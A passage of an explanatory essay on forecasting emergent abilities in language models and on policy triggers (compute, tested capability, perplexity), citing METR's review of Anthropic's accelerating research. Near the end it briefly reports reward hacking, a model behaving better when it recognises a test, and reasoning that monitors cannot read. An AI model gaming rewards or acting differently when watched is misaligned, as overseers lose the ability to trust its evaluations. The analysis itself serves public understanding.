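Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, so that revealing another quarter of the solution raises the score as much as training with ten times the compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 0.09% without help, which an ordinary test would record as zero. It scores 5% with half the solution and 27% with three-quarters. Three-quarters of the solution has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute, so the forecast for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and given no help is also 27%.

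In the main experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing, with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and the worked solution in its prompt. They fitted the formula to Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. The prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP.

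The researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking, neither of which requires a teacher. On AIME problems, they tried to predict the score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from the two smallest models in its family. The ordinary curve predicted nearly 100%, but the true score was 12%. The hinted forecast was off by three points. Across the model families and benchmarks in the main results, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

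This is good evidence that some jumps can be predicted from models that show no sign of the ability on the ordinary test. Accurate prediction also depends on careful measurement. The logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over several random seeds at most model sizes, but 10.2 points with one seed at each size. This fits the earlier finding that a single run per size can give a misleading curve.

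The method has not yet had a fair test for false alarms, which are predictions of abilities that never appear. The main results leave out combinations in which every model in a family scored zero, because the researchers considered those forecasts trivial. But a real forecaster would not know in advance that a family would stay at zero. Frequent false alarms would make the method a poor guide for safety decisions, even if it accurately predicted the abilities that did appear.

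Hints also require someone to know the answer. For logit mixing, the teacher must be better at the task than the models being tested. In this version, it must also use the same tokenizer. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a teacher from the same family as the tested models, the forecasts were poor. Truncation and masking need only a written solution, but most of the small Delphi models could make little use of one. Models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the whole solution.

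When scores are very low, it is unclear what a forecast should predict. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They ranked the models by average score and by how many problems they solved at least once in 50 attempts, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.05. A model that often solves a few problems and one that occasionally solves many can have the same average, but they may improve differently with more training.

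### How far ahead researchers can see

The four forecasts below show how different studies have met different parts of the test set out at the start.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Result | Did smaller models still fail? | Did the forecast come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | 1,000 times | Close for most groups of problems | No | Yes |
| Snell and colleagues, four benchmarks | Up to 4 times | Correct in some cases | Yes | No |
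| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0 points | No | No |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi on GSM8K | 1,000 times | Within 3 points | Yes | No |

Developers can forecast average loss across larger increases in compute than they can forecast benchmark scores. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. When a benchmark score is already above chance, developers can realistically predict it to within a few points for a run with up to about ten times more compute, provided the data and training method stay the same. When scores are not yet above chance, forecasts using hints have worked across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for one family of base models and one set of school mathematics problems.

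None of these methods has predicted in advance that a frontier model would gain an ability that smaller models lacked. The GPT-4 forecast comes closest in scale and timing, but the smaller models it was based on could already solve some of the problems. The hinted forecast covers a real jump, but the larger model already existed. That model was trained with 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used for the largest GPT-3 model in 2020. Frontier developers may have better unpublished forecasts.

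Wei's claim therefore holds for the method it described, since extrapolating from ordinary test scores does fail when those scores are still at the floor. The claim is too strong if it means that small models show no early signs of new abilities. The Delphi result is a clear counterexample, and PassUntil and fine-tuning also detect progress that ordinary scores miss.

Forecasting the abilities of a finished agent is harder than forecasting those of a base model. Krajewski and colleagues point out that instruction tuning and other later training can change scores in ways their formula does not cover. Reinforcement learning produced a jump in performance on Sun's factory puzzles with no change in model size, so a forecast based only on pre-training compute would have missed it. If the result also depends on the random seed, as in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, even a perfect forecaster could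 give only the probability that a particular run will succeed.

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest using hints with agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task. They have not tried this on dangerous abilities, which testers most want to be warned about. A frontier developer could do so by registering a forecast based on hints for a task that measures such an ability before its next large training run, then publishing the result whether or not the forecast was right.

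## What the gains and the debate mean for benefit and risk

The debate about emergence matters well beyond machine learning because governments and companies have to write rules for models that nobody has trained yet. Neither strict precautions nor leaving developers alone follows directly from the research, though people have used the debate to argue for both.

### Two policy arguments

The argument for precaution runs as follows:

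1. Some abilities appeared without warning as developers made language models larger.
2. Dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, could appear in the same way.
3. Nobody can prepare for an ability they do not expect.
4. Developers should therefore take precautions before they train or release a more capable model, even if current models seem safe.

The argument against alarm starts from Schaeffer's work on metrics:

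1. The apparent jumps came from the way researchers scored the models.
2. The underlying abilities improved smoothly.
3. Researchers can extrapolate smooth improvement.
4. Governments will therefore see dangerous abilities coming, and need not act on speculation.

Part of the argument against alarm has reached the US Congress, where the House Science Committee called the 2022 survey "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", according to CSET. That claim goes further than the published paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which attributed only some of the jumps to the choice of metric. Later experiments also found jumps that remain under graded metrics.

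The argument against alarm is weakest where it assumes that smooth progress is foreseeable. People can use a smooth measure to foresee an ability only if they chose the measure before the ability appeared. CSET's example is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time didn't seem to help. A graded measure that predicts when a future model would start to help may exist, but there is no obvious way to construct it. Even direct tests were slow, since developing and running such trials took almost a year after GPT-4's release, while people were already using the model.

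A dangerous ability can still cause harm when it is predictable, just as coastal towns still have to evacuate for a hurricane forecast days ahead. If such an ability can be predicted, that is a reason to prepare for it in time.

The argument for precaution also has gaps. The fact that some abilities surprised researchers does not show that a dangerous one is close. Taken literally, the argument would justify precautions before every training run, and it gives no way to decide how much delay is worth the benefits people lose by waiting. The forecasts made with hints show that at least one jump had early signs in small models, so not every ability appears "without warning." Developers who take precautions only when they make a model larger will miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning or a better prompt.

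For anyone who has to defend a hospital or a bank, the time between the first warning and the first serious harm, and the time it takes to put a defence in place, matter more than the shape of the curve. Yet the shape is decisive in both arguments.

### How steady gains cross a practical threshold

Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of its attempts. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, an improvement of less than one percentage point, it succeeds in 90%.

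If the error rate on each step halves every four months, the agent's progress looks like this:

| Month | Error rate per step | Success on all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% |
| 8 | 1% | 37% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 16 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 20 | 0.125% | 88% |

This agent improves gradually, and a researcher who knew how fast its error rate was falling could have predicted every row of the table. But within a year it goes from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not. If the defence takes three years to install, work on it has to begin two years before the top row, when the agent could hardly do the task.

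Real agents differ from this simple model because they can often notice a mistake and try again. If an agent with a 4% error rate per step catches every error and can retry the step once, its error rate falls to 0.16% and it completes the task 85% of the time. So a change to the software around a model could raise its success rate from 2% to 85% in a day, and no chart of model size, training compute or loss would show the increase.

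Costs create thresholds too. Suppose a criminal earns $1,000 from each successful attack, and each attempt uses $50 of computing. Attacks lose money when the success rate is below 5% and make money when it is above. A rise from 4% to 6% could therefore move the criminal from running no attacks to running as many as possible. If the price of an attempt fell to $30, the effect would be the same even if the model did not improve.

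### Diagnosis, research and mathematics

Beneficial uses have thresholds too, because few people want to rely on a medical system that is usually wrong. One of the better-tested examples is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, software that makes a language model act as a panel of physicians, which proposes diagnoses and picks the most informative tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes its test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case, then asks questions and orders examinations. A separate gatekeeper model reveals a finding only when asked for it. The score covers the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it.

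*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Journals choose cases partly because they are unusual, so these cases are a limited guide to ordinary practice. The consultations were also simulated, with a gatekeeper that gave clear answers where a real patient might forget details such as when the pain began. The test did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

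Evidence from real patients' cases is starting to appear. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases. The summary recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive, which seems right for now. Kearns points out that a mistaken estimate of a model's ability can harm patients if hospitals adopt the model too early.

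In research, faster work at one stage can lengthen the queue at the next. A laboratory that can test 10 ideas a month gains little if AI raises the number of ideas from 12 to 30, unless AI also helps it choose the best 10. So a sudden gain in ability may produce only a gradual gain in discoveries, the reverse of the network attack. The gain is also hard to measure by asking researchers. When METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff, it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

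Mathematics has less of a bottleneck, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems. One false step invalidates a proof, so mathematics is graded as harshly as any exact-match benchmark, but a reliable checker makes up for unreliable agents. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 0.03% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded, and the checker would identify it. A developer can therefore reach a new result by running a model more times, without training a larger one.

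### Software flaws and cryptography

Looking for security flaws also involves a huge search, but each possible flaw is easy to check because a tester can run an attack and see if it works. Mantell and Stewart report a sharp rise in disclosures after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release.

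The timing makes it likely that AI caused much of the rise, but it is much weaker evidence that the ability appeared suddenly. Companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release, so the June figures may include months of accumulated findings. The count also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. It partly reflects benefits, because organisations usually disclose a flaw so that users can install a fix. The danger comes from people who search for flaws in the same way but keep what they find secret, and from systems that nobody updates.

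A more serious case became public in early December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

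According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat from these flaws. In a separate notice on the same day, the NSA described a serious danger to the encryption that guards sensitive data. Both assessments may be right, because an adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. This matters greatly for secrets that must last ten years, but hardly at all for data that is soon out of date, such as last week's shopping records.

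Supporters of precaution can point out that the models had a dangerous ability that the public knew nothing about. But people outside the companies can't tell whether it came without warning, because they don't know how earlier models did on similar problems. The case is better evidence for testing models before release, since the companies found the weaknesses that way and had time to tell the government first.

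It also suggests that the ability does not depend on one lucky training run, because two companies reached it within a few months of each other. If so, other developers will probably reach it too, and withholding two sets of results gains limited time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers heard about the problem later and will need longer.

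### The pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI speeds up the development of AI, people have less time to respond. METR measured this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

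The published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. On the AECI, as on Epoch's own index, gaining points twice as fast does not necessarily mean twice as much useful progress.

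METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This reason is fair, because a detailed account of how to make faster progress could shorten everyone's time to respond. But the redactions leave the public with a trend in benchmark scores and METR's assurance that the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work.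 However, METR depends on AI companies for access, and has acknowledged that criticising their redactions could reduce that access.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Suppose that growth in compute contributed an amount c to yearly progress, and better methods an amount s. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve x times as fast, where

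c + xs = 2(c + s), so x = 2 + c/s

If compute and methods used to contribute equally, x is 3. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute, tripling that rate with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first.

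The estimate depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's figure, but METR's doubts about such surveys apply to this one too. The safest conclusion is that if AI has doubled overall progress through better methods alone, it has more than doubled the output of the research itself.

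This acceleration surprised experts even though it is a change in a trend rather than a sudden new ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected it and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after. The unreleased models fill in the curve. An apparent jump can therefore come from a company's release schedule as well as from the metric used, and only people inside the company would know.

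### Training compute as a trigger for rules

Rules that place extra duties on developers of advanced models need a measurable trigger for when those duties begin. The three main candidates suit different views of emergence.

| Trigger | When a developer can measure it | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts, as a plan | Dangerous abilities come with scale, whichever abilities they turn out to be |
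| Tested capability | After training | Abilities grow slowly enough for tests to catch them early |
| Pre-training loss (perplexity) | During and after pre-training | Abilities appear as loss falls, and later training adds little |

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 32 times what OpenAI used for the largest GPT-3 model. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold or change it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the perplexity debate.

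A compute threshold suits people who expect new abilities to appear unpredictably, because regulators can apply it without guessing which ability will come next. Developers also know their planned compute before they spend the money. The threshold makes sense even if nothing special happens at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, as long as models trained with more compute tend to have more abilities that nobody has checked.

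Developers keep getting more ability from the same compute, which is a problem for compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years. This has already affected the American laws. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The EU's presumption may well still cover these models, but as methods improve, a low threshold also covers more models that pose no unusual danger.

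Epoch AI thinks reasoning training probably adds more capability per unit of compute than pre-training does. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that lawmakers were relying on pre-training scale just as companies were turning to other methods. The EU's threshold is based on total training compute, which can include reinforcement learning, but it weights reinforcement learning and pre-training equally. It doesn't account for running thousands of copies of a finished model at once, or for software like MAI-DxO that gets more from an existing model.

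Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers have to run tests than for deciding which models are dangerous. It is a rather crude measure, but it is easy to calculate, available early, and good enough for choosing who must run tests.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on tests of what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is at, or about to reach, twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup plausibly comes from automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

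This measures the ability people are worried about, wherever it came from. It works if abilities grow gradually, or if the company sets the trigger well below the danger point. In the example of the 100-step attack, suppose a company tests its agent every four months. With a trigger at 50% success, the agent scores 37% at month 8, below the trigger, and 61% at month 12. With a trigger at 10%, the company gets its warning at month 4, eight months earlier. A safety margin can partly replace a good forecast, but not if the ability appears suddenly between two tests.

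Anthropic's experience shows how hard the threshold is to apply. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

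METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so better arithmetic will not settle whether a company has crossed it. The company's obligations depend on the burden of proof. With an estimate of 1.97, a company that must act only once it has clearly crossed the threshold can carry on as before, but one that must act unless it can show it is below the threshold already has new duties. The stricter rule makes more sense for a threshold meant as an early warning, because a false alarm wastes some effort, while a missed one could do much more harm.

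A model can cross such a line while the risk of disaster remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report. In May, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

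Without outside reviewers, none of this would have become public. A company that writes the threshold, chooses the tests and keeps the data can easily read a borderline result in its own favour, even in good faith. Tests can also miss abilities. CSET points out that they can show that a model has an ability but rarely that it lacks one, because it is hard to elicit everything a model can do. It adds that people cannot test for a danger they have not thought of.

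### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This measure might cover dangers nobody has thought of. To start the process, OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own code. Under the proposal, companies would agree on common limits, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

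Perplexity summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, does not saturate the way benchmarks do, and is available before the risky stage of reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also hopes that it can give early warning of emergent abilities that no test has yet revealed. This is close to the view of Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear when loss falls below a certain value. If they are right, limiting how low loss may fall holds back unknown abilities along with known ones.

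But it does not show where a limit on loss should be set. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. This is a fair description of the forecasting record. A limit could slow progress even if nobody knows what it prevents, so it is reasonable as a precaution, but it gives little reason to call a model just above the limit safe.

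The most detailed reply came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models, with their scores on Anthropic's index, show how much that can be:

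| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Anthropic's models show a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

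Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. Developers normally worry about models that look better than they are, but under a limit they would want their loss to look worse. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, a developer could do this by changing the last phase of pre-training, with little effect on the finished agent. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so the developer would lose almost nothing by making it worse. To make an agent do worse on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it.

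The remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score at the expense of what the developer wanted. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through post-training together, Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Four models is a small sample, and 机器之心 notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, which could explain some of its good behaviour.

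Kaplan concedes a risk in the other direction, which is that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan answers that developers can build the monitors from stronger models too. Whether monitoring will keep up is an open question, and it matters more to the choice between the two plans than any of the figures on misbehaviour.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Epoch's rate for reasoning models would fall from 14 points a year to about seven, close to the rate before reasoning models arrived. Nobody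 knows whether the result applies to closed models. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would also put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

A limit on loss would also be hard to set at a steady pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Capability scores have sped up much less. A drop in loss that once took several years now takes months and brings a different gain in ability. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the acceleration is partly a measurement artefact, since OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so companies would need a common test before a shared limit could be set.

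Kaplan would keep loss as an early signal and add other measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. A set of measures is harder to game than one number, but it is also harder to enforce, because a company that passes two tests and fails a third can dispute what the failure means.

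Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule that does not depend on forecasts. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait a set number of days before using it to help build the next one, and evaluators would use that time to find out what the model can do. This would help whether abilities arrive gradually or all at once. But trials like RAND's took almost a year to design and carry out, so the wait would be long enough only if evaluators had their trials ready before the model existed.
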